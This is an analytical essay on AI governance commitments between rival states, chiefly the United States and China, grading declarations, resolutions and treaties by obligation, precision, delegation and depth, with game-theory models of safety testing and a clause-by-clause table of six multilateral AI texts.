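# AI governance commitments among rival states: their pattern, their force and what they show about cooperation on AI safety

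## The kinds of promise states make about AI, and how to grade them

International commitments on artificial intelligence (AI) are promises that governments make to one another about how they will develop, use and control the technology. Governments have made many since 2023, at global summits, at the United Nations (UN) and after meetings between pairs of leaders. Most are soft law, meaning written commitments that guide conduct without full legal force. Natorski (2025) argues in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that companies and campaign groups often take part in the talks, but that governments still decide the agenda and the text.

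Promises between rivals are the hard case, and the most important rivals here are the United States and China. In Washington in September 2026, the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, said that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, according to *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. That November, in the week the two presidents next met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Russia is the third most important rival,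 more because of its nuclear arsenal and its veto in the UN Security Council than because of the AI it builds.

Allies have many other dealings that a broken promise would spoil, and they seldom profit from each other's weakness. A rival may do best by breaking a promise that the other side keeps. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive game. In a coordination game, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, nobody gains by deviating. Allies often cheat each other over trade, so the difference is one of degree, but military rivals have more to gain from cheating and more reason to hide it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, describe breaches of the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships. One Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent, and two American aircraft carriers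 came to nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. The United States missed most of Japan's breaches, and domestic politics kept it from responding to the ones it knew about.

### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

The weakest instrument is a readout, one government's account of a meeting. The other side has not necessarily approved it, so it binds nobody and is uncertain evidence even of what the leaders agreed. Xi and the US president, Donald Trump, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and to keep it under human control. The account mentions no agreement on military AI, but a day later Bessent said on television that the presidents had made one. AsiaOne quotes him first as saying that it covered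 "any military decisions" and then that it covered only "major" operations. The Chinese and American accounts do not contradict each other, but someone who read only the Chinese one would not know about a military promise.

If two governments coordinate their readouts, the texts can be nearly the same. The United States and China did this in September 2026 for their readouts on a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both sides' nearly identical wording.

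Both governments approve a single text for a joint statement, so the wording is settled, but the statement normally creates no legal duty. According to *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a standard article on how far international commitments resemble law, a state can appeal to the norm in such a text when arguing with the other side and use political remedies, but it cannot bring a legal claim or use legal procedures.

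A summit declaration has the same legal effect but more signatories. The AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and New Delhi in 2026 each produced one. A state that goes back on a declaration has to answer to more governments, but a text that dozens of governments must accept is also likely to commit each of them to less.

Every member state has a vote on resolutions of the UN General Assembly. The Assembly has no formal power to legislate, but many of its declarations set out norms in the language of law. Abbott and colleagues call such texts "highly problematic" in legal terms, because over time they can shape what states do and expect, and so contribute to customary law (rules that arise from the settled practice of states) or to later treaties. A state that voted for a resolution may also find it harder to object to a firmer version later. Lawyers dispute how much of this happens and how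 soon. The Assembly adopted a resolution on AI and sustainable development in 2024.

A memorandum of understanding is usually a working document between two governments or ministries, with more practical detail than a declaration. After the September 2026 summit, China's foreign ministry said that China and the United States would sign one on preventing crises between their militaries (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Most memoranda have no legal force, but a document can be a binding treaty even if it is called a memorandum, as the International Court of Justice held in 2017 in a case between Kenya and Somalia.

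Whether a commitment is legally binding depends on what the states intended. The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, is drafting guidance on how to tell, and the chair of its drafting committee described the provisional text in *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife 2026). A clause that disclaims legal force is "normally sufficient" to show that the states did not mean to bind themselves, but it can fail if the rest of the document contradicts it, for instance by including a procedure for settling disputes. Without such a clause, a lawyer has to weigh all the evidence, including the circumstances of adoption and what the states did afterwards. Sources differ on whether to presume that such a document is binding. Abbott and colleagues wrote in 2000 that significant agreements between states count as binding unless the parties indicate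 otherwise, while Fife reports that some members of the committee rejected any such inference.

A treaty is the strongest instrument. States sign it, usually ratify it, and register it with the UN. They must then perform it in good faith, even if it conflicts with their domestic law or their preferences change. A state that breaches it is legally responsible whether or not it meant to, and the injured state may demand reparation or take proportionate countermeasures. But most arms control treaties repeat a withdrawal clause from the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The clause lets a party leave if it judges for itself that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

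### Obligation, precision and delegation

The name of an instrument is a poor guide to its strength. Abbott and colleagues use three scales instead. Obligation is how far a commitment legally binds a state. Precision is how clearly the commitment defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority states have given a third party to interpret the commitment, apply it, settle disputes about it or make further rules.

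Legal force, precision and delegation can vary independently. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the Cold War blocs agreed on principles for security in Europe, disclaimed legal force and delegated little authority, but it was fairly precise. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is binding, yet its sixth article commits the parties only to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament. *The Concept of International Delegation*, an article that treats delegation as a grant of authority by states, points out that a precise text can leave an outside body with less authority. For this reason, the United States pressed for exact definitions of crimes in 1998, to narrow the powers of the new International Criminal Court.

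Abbott and colleagues list indicators for each scale, from high to low, but when they compare real agreements they mark each scale only as high or low. They also complain of an earlier four-point scale whose author never defined the four points. Grouping their indicators into four steps gives a usable set of grades:

| Grade | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No shared text, or a text that disclaims legal force | Nobody could tell whether a state had complied | The states alone interpret the promise and bargain over disputes |
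| 1 | A shared text without legal force but with no disclaimer, or a treaty clause that only exhorts | A general standard that leaves wide discretion | A standing body can host talks, mediate or recommend |
| 2 | A legal duty with conditions, reservations or an exit clause | A definite rule with real but limited questions of interpretation | An outside body can monitor and publish, or give non-binding rulings |
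| 3 | An unconditional legal duty | A definite rule with only narrow questions of interpretation | A court, arbitrator or agency can issue binding decisions |

On these grades the Limited Test Ban Treaty scores about 2 for obligation, because of its exit clause, 3 for precision and 0 for delegation. Adding the scores would be a mistake because a step on one scale is not worth a step on another, and different clauses of one document can earn different grades. When Abbott and colleagues rank agreements, they give obligation the most weight and precision the least. Precision probably deserves more weight than they give it when the promises are between rivals. A domestic court can turn a vague statute into firm rules case by case, but where no outside body has that power, as the same article notes, the states that a vague norm is meant to govern usually interpret it themselves.

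Two invented examples show how the grading works. The first, "we will promote safe AI", scores 1 for obligation when it appears in a summit declaration without a disclaimer. It scores 0 for precision because almost any policy, including a government's existing one, could count as promoting safe AI, and no conduct would clearly break the promise. It also scores 0 for delegation because it names no outside body. Moving the sentence into a treaty would hardly strengthen it. Obligation might stay at 1 because the clause only exhorts, and anyone who complained would still be unable to point to a clear breach.

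The second promise is "each party will notify the other within 24 hours of an incident of type X". It scores 3 for precision if the text defines type X and specifies when the 24 hours begin. If the text leaves open whether they run from the incident or from its discovery, 2 is fairer, because a government could leave a problem unreported for weeks and claim to have kept its word. The score for obligation depends on the surrounding document, because the promise's wording is mixed. "Party" is treaty vocabulary, which is why the International Law Commission's drafters chose "participants" for non-binding texts. But many drafters use "will" when they want to avoid a legal duty and "shall" when they want to create one. The sentence scores 0 for obligation in a memorandum with a disclaimer and 2 in a treaty with the usual exit clause. It scores 0 for delegation in either case, since only the two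 governments would judge whether a notice was late. A joint commission that met to review notices would raise the delegation score to 1, and an outside inspectorate that published its findings would raise it to 2.

The Shenzhen promise on military AI is much closer to the first sentence than the second. There is no shared text, so it scores 0 for obligation. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the promise will work. "Involved" could mean that a commander chooses each target or that an officer presses a button once.

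### Depth

None of the three scales measures how much a promise changes what states do. A precise rule can require little change. A driver who takes "drive slowly" seriously may go slower than one who faces a limit of 55 miles per hour and would have driven at 50 anyway. Downs and colleagues define the depth of an agreement as how far it obliges states to act differently from how they would have acted without it. The 24-hour rule is shallow if both governments would have called anyway, and deep if one of them would have hidden the incident.

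To show why depth matters, they imagine a school-board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at their concerts, finds no more than in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose which treaties to join, so a good record of compliance means little until one knows how hard the promises were to keep.

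Binding agreements can be very shallow. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in 1972, froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers, but the United States was building none at the time and the Soviet Union could finish those it had begun. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is legally binding and highly precise, but Downs and colleagues note that most of the early cuts in emissions came before ratification. They cite a study which concluded that polluters were already prepared to make the reductions in the protocol.

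An agreement with almost no legal form can be deep. In October 1962 the Soviet Union agreed to remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba. In return the United States promised not to invade the island and, in a private oral assurance, to remove its own missiles from Turkey. No treaty recorded the bargain, but both sides removed their missiles within months.

Neither side needed a court to hold the other to it, because each could foresee the consequences of a breach. This fits the main argument of Downs and colleagues that deeper agreements need stronger threats behind them, whatever their source. Their example is two states that would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without a deal. As the agreed cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. A 5 percent cut holds if each side would answer cheating with two periods of retaliation. Under the model's assumptions,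 even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

Depth is harder to grade than legal form, because nobody observes what a state would have done without the agreement. Downs and colleagues suggest comparing the promise instead with either the situation on the day of signing or the trend in the years before it. For AI, the choice of baseline could reverse the grade. A promise to train no model with more computing power than today's largest model used would require no change from the situation at signing, so it would be shallow by the first measure. Measured against a steeply rising trend in computing power, the same promise would be among the deepest the two governments could make.

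## Four readings of what AI declarations mean

Because depth is hard to measure, scholars disagree about what AI declarations mean. Some hold that rivals promise only what requires no sacrifice. Others see modest pledges as first steps towards firmer ones. A third group sees them as practical cooperation against a few shared dangers, and a fourth treats declarations mainly as a way to compete over who writes the rules.

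Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start government talks on AI. Any of these views can explain that agreement. Talks require little of either country, they may lead to something more, the two countries share some dangers, and both presidents want to look like leaders in the field. The views differ more on what should follow.

### Rivals promise only what costs them nothing

Downs and colleagues wrote their article to challenge what they call the managerial school, whose members included Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and Oran Young. These scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. When a state does break a treaty, they argued, the usual causes are unclear wording, a lack of money or skill, or social and economic changes beyond the government's control. They recommended better ways of settling disputes, technical help and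 more openness. Downs and colleagues accept that states have a good record of keeping treaties, but they think this is mostly because the promises are easy to keep.

A small game shows how states can keep such a promise perfectly without changing anything they do. Two rivals each decide how many months their laboratories must test a new AI model before releasing it, d₁ in the first country and d₂ in the second. A dangerous model can do harm anywhere, so every month of testing in either country is worth 2 units of safety to both. Testing also delays a country's own models, and the cost of delay grows faster than the number of months. The first state's payoff is

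2(d₁ + d₂) − ½d₁²

and the second state's is the same with ½d₂² at the end.

After d months, further testing loses a state d units per month through delay and gains it 2 units per month in safety, so a state that considers only itself stops at two months. If both do this, each gets 2 × 4 − 2 = 6. But each month of testing is also worth 2 units to the other state. If both governments count that benefit, they should test for four months, and each then gets 2 × 8 − 8 = 8. If one state tests for only two months while its rival tests for four, it gets 2 × 6 − 2 = 10 and its rival gets 2 × 6 − 8 = 4.

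| Payoffs (A, B) | B tests for 2 months | B tests for 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| A tests for 2 months | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| A tests for 4 months | 4, 10 | 8, 8 |

Each state does better by testing for two months, whatever the other does, although both would prefer the result if they both tested for four. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both states would always comply with a treaty that required two months of testing, and inspectors could confirm this every year, but they would have tested for two months anyway. A four-month treaty would leave both better off, but both would be tempted to break it.

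The four-month treaty can survive if the states play the game repeatedly. Suppose that each state detects a breach in time for the next round and responds by returning permanently to two months. A state that cheats then gains 2 units once (10 instead of 8) and loses 2 units in every later round (6 instead of 8). If a state values each round at a fraction w of the round before, the later losses add up to 2w/(1 − w). They at least equal the gain when w is 0.5 or more. Slower detection makes the treaty harder to sustain. If a state can cheat for two rounds before the other responds, w must be at least 0.71, and with four rounds it must be at least 0.84.

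Governments in an AI race could fall short of a weight of 0.5. A government that expects one side to pull permanently ahead within a few years has little reason to fear retaliation after that.

Downs and colleagues expect enforcement to grow as promises get deeper, and they find that pattern in trade. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, either party to a dispute could veto the ruling, and members used sanctions only once. When governments agreed in the 1990s to lower trade barriers much further, they also gave up the veto. Under the new World Trade Organization, a ruling stands unless all members reject it.

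Their shipping example is more open to argument. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which were expensive and took up cargo space, and compliance became almost perfect. Managerial scholars credit the new openness. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could now detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. But an inspector can also see a tank in port far more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. Because the reform made breaches both easier to detect and more expensive, the example can't show which change did more to improve compliance.

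Some deep agreements had no enforcement provisions. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles in Europe and later to cut strategic nuclear warheads by about 40 percent. Downs and colleagues reply that these cuts are measured against the behaviour of the old Soviet system, which no longer existed, so they may have been less of a sacrifice than they look. This is less convincing for the missile treaty, which the Soviet Union signed in 1987, four years before it broke up. The reply also makes their theory harder to refute, because a defender can always say that a surprising agreement reflected changed interests. They concede that new technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined, but argue that policymakers know much less about how to change those things on purpose.

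*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) explains why AI might be an especially bad case. Abiri describes a belief he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He finds it in a speech at the 2025 Paris AI summit, where the US vice-president, J. D. Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. That year the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation by the American states, though it never became law. Abiri argues that this competitive logic limits what governments will do at home and leaves international coordination with "toothless declarations of principle".

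The testing game can represent the race. Suppose a state also loses 1 unit for every month it tests longer than its rival, and gains 1 for every month it tests less. Acting alone, each state now tests for only one month and gets 3.5 instead of 6. The two-month treaty that changed nothing before would now double testing, and each state would have a reason to break it. So the depth of a promise depends partly on how fierce the rivalry is, and even a modest safety pledge can be demanding in a race.

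Unlike Downs and colleagues, Abiri thinks governments have misjudged their own interests. He argues that a country that drops its safeguards gains only a brief lead, since the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. On a similar measure, the gap was still 2.7 percent in March 2026, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Abiri also argues that well-designed rules often help innovation. If governments came to believe this, they would test more even without an agreement. His argument is weaker if a short lead is worth a lot, as Bessent evidently believes.

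The Beijing summit gives the sceptics some support. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding, 2026), an analysis for the conservative Heritage Foundation, lists the two governments' announcements. China was to buy 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of American farm products a year through 2028. The list includes no promise on AI, and Harding concludes that the summit changed nothing structural in the relationship. Governments can evidently put numbers in their promises when they want to. However, aircraft are easier to count than safety measures, and an aircraft sale benefits both buyer and seller at once.

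### Modest pledges are first steps

In *Pathways to international cooperation*, Abbott and Snidal (2009) examine how states move from one level or type of cooperation to another. They also helped devise the scales of obligation, precision and delegation, which they used in their 2000 theory of soft law. In this theory, a commitment is soft if it is weak on any of the three scales, and states choose between hard and soft commitments by comparing their advantages and disadvantages. Shaffer and Pollack (2010) summarise and then criticise the theory in *Hard vs. Soft Law*.

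Hard law makes a promise more believable because breaking it has worse consequences, and it can give a court or committee the power to fill gaps in the text. But states bargain long and hard over binding text, which is difficult to change later. Soft law is quicker to negotiate and intrudes less on sovereignty, and governments can revise it as they learn. Abbott and Snidal therefore expect soft law where there are many parties, the facts are uncertain, ratification at home would be difficult, the subject is politically charged, or some states would gain much more than others.

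AI cooperation between rivals meets most of these conditions. If the theory is right, the lack of a treaty does not show that governments are insincere, since sincere governments would also start with soft commitments. But according to the theory, states also tend to choose hard law where cooperation would bring large benefits and cheating is both likely and harmful. A deal to slow down AI development fits that description fairly well, so hard law may be most needed for the deal where governments are least willing to accept it.

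Defenders of soft law add that states will aim higher if they need not worry about enforcement. This appears to contradict Downs and colleagues, who argue that deeper promises need stronger threats. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala, quoted by Shaffer and Pollack, resolves part of the disagreement by separating compliance from effectiveness. A state complies when its conduct matches the rule, while a rule is effective when it changes what the state does, whether or not the state fully complies. In the testing game, two states that promised four months and tested for only three would break their word, but each would get 7.5, against 6 if both kept a two-month promise.

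The game also gives some support to going step by step. A three-month treaty raises each state's payoff from 6 to 7.5 out of a possible 8, which is three quarters of the available gain. It also cuts the temptation to cheat from 2 units under the best agreement to 0.5, and it holds if states give the next round a weight of only 0.25. Rivals who do not trust each other enough for the best agreement can therefore still get most of its value from a more modest one. But even the three-month treaty requires a month more than the states would choose alone, so the game does not support starting with a promise that requires nothing.

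Abbott and Snidal describe three routes from weak cooperation to strong, according to Shaffer and Pollack. States can begin with a framework convention, which is a binding but general treaty, and add detail later. A few states can make an agreement that others join over time. States can also begin with a non-binding text and turn it into a binding one. These routes can be combined. For AI, two governments might first endorse the principle of testing, then agree on which tests to use, and later invite other countries to accept the same tests as a duty.

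The most basic way this could happen is probably through a shared vocabulary. Two governments cannot warn each other about AI "incidents" if one includes a data leak and the other means only a physical disaster. Scholars who stress learning, such as David Trubek, think that comparing results, reviewing each other's work and exchanging good practice can build common ideas and some trust, after which non-binding standards may become binding. Something like a common vocabulary for testing has begun to appear. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, reports that Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's. But researchers can read each other's publications without a declaration, so diplomacy may have contributed little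 to this.

Working contacts have a poor record so far. At the first US–China meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts who wanted to discuss extreme risks. China sent foreign policy officials who, in Singer's account, wanted Washington to lift its export controls. The governments never scheduled a second round, and the talks lapsed for two years. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) dates the turning point to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. The talks therefore seem to have revived more because of a new danger than because of any trust left over from Geneva. Both articles do draw a practical lesson from the failed meeting, which is that the two governments should send people who can discuss the same subject.

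Concern for reputation gives states less reason to keep their pledges than it might seem. Shaffer and Pollack note the legal scholar Andrew Guzman's argument that states choose soft law because breaking it does less harm to their reputation. If he is right, the low risk to reputation that makes a pledge easy to sign also makes it easy to abandon. Rivals also already expect bad faith from each other, so breaking a promise may damage a state's reputation more with third countries than with its rival.

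Pledges may have more effect through the people at home who can use them. Government agencies, local officials, business associations and campaign groups can use a non-binding text without waiting for a legislature to pass a law. An official who wants money for a testing institute can quote the president's promise to the finance ministry. In the United States, campaigners can also take the promise to the press or to Congress. China gives independent groups much less room, so pressure there would have to come mostly from ministries, laboratories and state-backed experts. Whether this often changes policy is an empirical question.

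Abbott and Snidal wrote that soft law is sometimes a "way station" to harder law and often "preferable on its own terms". The stronger claim that today's AI declarations will turn into binding rules needs evidence that, over a few years, later texts from the same governments contain clearer duties, more exact rules or some role for an outside body. Without a time limit, the claim can't be tested, because a supporter can always answer that it is too early.

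The promises on weapons show why progress can be hard to judge. In 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen promise extends to a much wider range of military decisions, but its limits are far less clear.

### Rivals can cooperate on narrow shared dangers

Several American writers set aside the question of whether pledges will harden. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, want the new talks to remain an exchange of technical knowledge, without bargaining over what either side would give up in return. Officials and experts would compare how they test models for a short list of risks, including help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cause a disaster in critical infrastructure. They call this approach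 "parallel", a word they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

Singer, also at Carnegie, makes a similar case. He rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would ease its export controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures. He thinks talks have a better chance now than in 2024 because experts on both sides take extreme risks seriously and neither government can contain the misuse of AI alone, since a model built in one country can do damage in the other.

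People who support talks on narrow dangers disagree about how much the talks should try to achieve. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would somewhat limit China's development of AI, and he would accept modest limits on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo hopes for a way to manage crises, with agreed red lines on matters such as cyber operations and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think both expect too much at this stage. They would postpone red lines until the two sides have built a minimum of trust.

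The Brookings writers take the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as their model. In their account, each government wanted to keep humans in control for its own reasons, and the two negotiated only when and how to announce it. Downs and colleagues would call that a shallow promise. The Brookings writers hardly disagree, but they think such a statement is still worth having. One possible reason is that each military learns something about the other's intentions, though not much, because a state that planned to automate its nuclear launches would also have every reason to sign.

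Technical exchange has a better justification, because it can change what each side wants to do. In the original testing game, without the race, suppose that shared methods halve each state's cost of testing, from half of d² to a quarter of d². Each state would then choose four months on its own, without a pledge. But the best joint policy would rise to eight months, and a pledge to go from four to eight would again tempt both sides to cheat. Exchange can improve what self-interested states do, but it cannot make their choices match what would be best for both.

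It is also hard to find a danger separate from the competition. Bessent said in May that the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and Fudan University describes this as a shared threat that both governments can accept. But nearly all of China's models are open, so anyone can download and modify them, which makes the developer's safeguards hard to maintain. American policy encourages open models too. MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to cover ways of making open models safer, but they advise the United States not to press China to restrict them, because China would see that as an attack on its industry. This is probably wise diplomacy, but it takes restrictions, the most direct way of keeping models away from criminals, off the agenda.

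The handling of Mythos raises the same doubt. Anthropic gave the model to a group of organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers found the weaknesses. The group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic refused a request for access from a Chinese think tank. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that access is too sensitive to discuss. Singer would also exclude from talks the methods each side uses to get models to disclose sensitive data, and specialised biological knowledge that could increase the risks. That still leaves useful subjects, such as how to organise a red team, a group that attacks a model to find its faults. But if the governments remove every topic with military or commercial value, they may have little left to share that the other side could not find in published research.

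If rivals can cooperate on narrow dangers, their safety talks should continue even as the rivalry gets worse elsewhere. McGuire wants tighter export controls and thinks they would not prevent cooperation on safety. The Shenzhen summit was an early test, since the promise on military AI and the new American chip restrictions came in the same week. It is encouraging that the two issues stayed separate for a week, but a longer crisis, such as one over Taiwan, would be a much harder test.

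### Declarations are moves in a contest for partners and authority

Shaffer and Pollack argue that most writing on soft law ignores power. Scholars had treated hard and soft law as alternatives, or as complements that build on each other. Shaffer and Pollack say that states unhappy with an existing rule often promote a new text to weaken it. These states may take the subject to an organisation where they have more support, which is known as forum shopping. They can thus deliberately create inconsistencies between rules and then exploit them.

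This argument depends on a different kind of game from the testing example. Suppose two states both want a single world standard for testing AI. The state whose standard is adopted gets 3 points, the other gets 1, and both get nothing if each keeps its own. Once they have settled on a standard, neither has a reason to cheat, because even the state that gave up its own standard would drop from 1 to 0 by leaving. They disagree only about which standard to adopt. Game theorists call this the Battle of the Sexes. Shaffer and Pollack cite a search that found only 75 law articles mentioning this game, compared with more than 3,000 mentioning the prisoner's dilemma.

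The two games lead to different expectations. If the problem is cheating, negotiators should care most about inspections and penalties. If the problem is choosing a standard, they should argue about wording, membership and which organisation takes charge. Shaffer and Pollack add that in a contest over standards, governments begin to bargain over non-binding texts as hard as they would over binding ones, and soft law loses much of the open exchange that made it attractive. Such hard bargaining is difficult to reconcile with the claim that AI declarations mean nothing, since governments would have no reason to fight over the wording of a meaningless text.

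Bessent's description of American aims fits this view. He said the United States would put its best practices and values into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". Fudan University in Shanghai reads this as a sign that the United States wants to lead on global norms, with its talks with China serving as a template that could influence other regions. China has proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, while the G7 group of rich democracies has heard an idea for a coalition led by the United States, as MacCarthy and Schonander report. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments launched in 2024 to share research on AI risks, left China out. Governments can also compete over the absence of rules, and Abiri describes American pressure on allies to regulate less.

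A state can also use a declaration against another state that signed it. In Beijing the United States endorsed a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" with China. Harding notes that the White House added the words "fairness and reciprocity" so that it could treat its support as conditional, while the Chinese account tied the idea to respect for each side's core interests. Harding warns that China might later call American arms sales to Taiwan a breach of the shared understanding and use that to justify retaliation. The phrase concerns the whole relationship rather than AI in particular, but a vague promise of "responsible" AI would likewise let either side accuse the other of a breach and use that to justify retaliation.

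When powerful states agree and the division of gains causes little conflict, Shaffer and Pollack expect soft and hard law to support each other, much as Abbott and Snidal describe. Their main example of conflict is the dispute over genetically modified food between the United States and the European Union, who are allies arguing about trade, so applying the theory to military rivals is a reasonable extension of it. Preventing a terrorist attack with a biological weapon probably causes little conflict over the division of gains, but a world standard that favours one country's models and cloud services could cause a great deal.

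The view can also explain too much, because almost any public act by a great power, even a sincere one, could be a bid for influence. A contest for partners can still bring them practical benefits, since a state that wants other countries' support may have to offer them training, equipment or money. The view is less good at explaining dull, practical arrangements between two governments. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 may have won both some credit for responsibility, but it would be most useful in a crisis, when the two would probably talk in private.

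### What would tell the readings apart

More than one of these readings can be right about the same document. A declaration might contain a sentence on human control that requires nothing of its signatories, a phrase that one government inserted to please its partners, and a plan for expert meetings that leads to firmer commitments. Comparing the readings therefore works better for individual promises than for whole texts. It also requires observations that one reading explains much more easily than the others.

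| Point of disagreement | Promises cost nothing | Pledges are first steps | Rivals cooperate on narrow dangers | Declarations are moves in a contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What will rivals agree on? | What each already does or plans to do | General principles first, details later | Misuse by criminals, accidents and other dangers to both | Principles that appeal to third countries |
| What happens to vague pledges? | They stay vague wherever precision would be costly | They gain duties, detail or an outside body within a few years | They can stay informal and still be useful | Rival texts multiply in different organisations |
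| Why would a state keep its word? | It has no reason to break it, or it fears retaliation | Habit, reputation and pressure at home | The conduct serves its own interests | It wants to keep partners and embarrass its rival |
| What changes in practice? | Almost nothing | Officials and domestic groups gradually shift policy | Both sides test and protect systems better | Influence over partners and standards, more than safety |
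| What would count against the view? | A rival takes a costly safety measure because of a pledge, and keeps to it with no threat behind it | The same governments repeat the same wording for years, with no new duty, detail or body | Governments break off safety talks over chips or Taiwan, or withhold what the other needs against a shared danger | Rivals accept a costly joint rule in private, with no partners to win by it |

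## Which commitments recur in declarations that rivals have both signed

Since 2023 the United States and China have both joined at least six multilateral texts on AI. A clause-by-clause count gives a rough idea of what the two rivals will agree on. In every text they accept that poorer countries should have better access to AI, that each government may follow its own approach, and that everyone should keep talking. They endorse safety testing in only two of the six, both from before mid-2024.

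### Who joined each text

Britain hosted the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park, in November 2023. The UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China but not Russia.

The United States led the drafting of UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The draft of 11 March 2024 does not list China as a sponsor, but China was one of 123 co-sponsors when the Assembly adopted the resolution ten days later, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. In July, China led the Assembly's resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), and the United States supported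 it. The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote, which is weaker evidence of consent than a signature because a government can let a clause it dislikes pass without objecting.

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) has 21 members, including the United States, China and Russia, and decides by consensus. Its leaders endorsed an AI Initiative in Gyeongju, South Korea, in November 2025, according to APEC (2025). Trump was absent, and The Star's *Asia-Pacific leaders call for shared trade benefits as Apec summit wraps up* (2025) names Bessent as the American in the leaders' photograph. In July 2026 APEC's digital ministers agreed a statement in Chengdu, China, and an APEC forum on AI issued a shorter one there a day later. Both contain the same sentence on open-source models, so the table below treats them as one text.

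India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The United States, China and Russia all endorsed the resulting New Delhi Declaration, as ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports.

The Global Digital Compact of September 2024 also belongs to this group. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote, as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future, after Russia and a few allies tried and failed to amend the pact. The compact covers digital policy in general, and only one of its five objectives concerns AI. It is not in the table because counting its clauses on a topic such as cybersecurity would mean deciding which passages about the internet are also about AI. In the part on AI, governments promised to promote human oversight, to help developing countries build skills, and to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue.

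### What the six texts have in common

A commitment counts as present if the governments endorse the conduct, even with a verb as weak as "recognize", but not if the passage only names a danger without proposing a response. Each number is a grade for precision, from 0 to 3, on the scale used earlier for the invented promises, and a dash means the commitment is absent. Respect for sovereignty has no grade because it preserves a government's freedom and requires nothing of it.

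| Commitment | Bletchley, 2023 | Resolution 78/265, 2024 | Resolution 78/311, 2024 | APEC AI Initiative, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 | APEC Chengdu, 2026 | Texts out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – | 2 |
| Human control | 0 | 1 | – | – | – | – | 2 |
| Misuse | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | 0 | 3 |
| Cybersecurity | 0 | 1 | – | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Incident notification | – | 1 | – | – | – | – | 1 |
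| Development and access | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Respect for sovereignty | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 6 |
| Further talks | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| **Commitments present** | 7 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | |
| **Obligation** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

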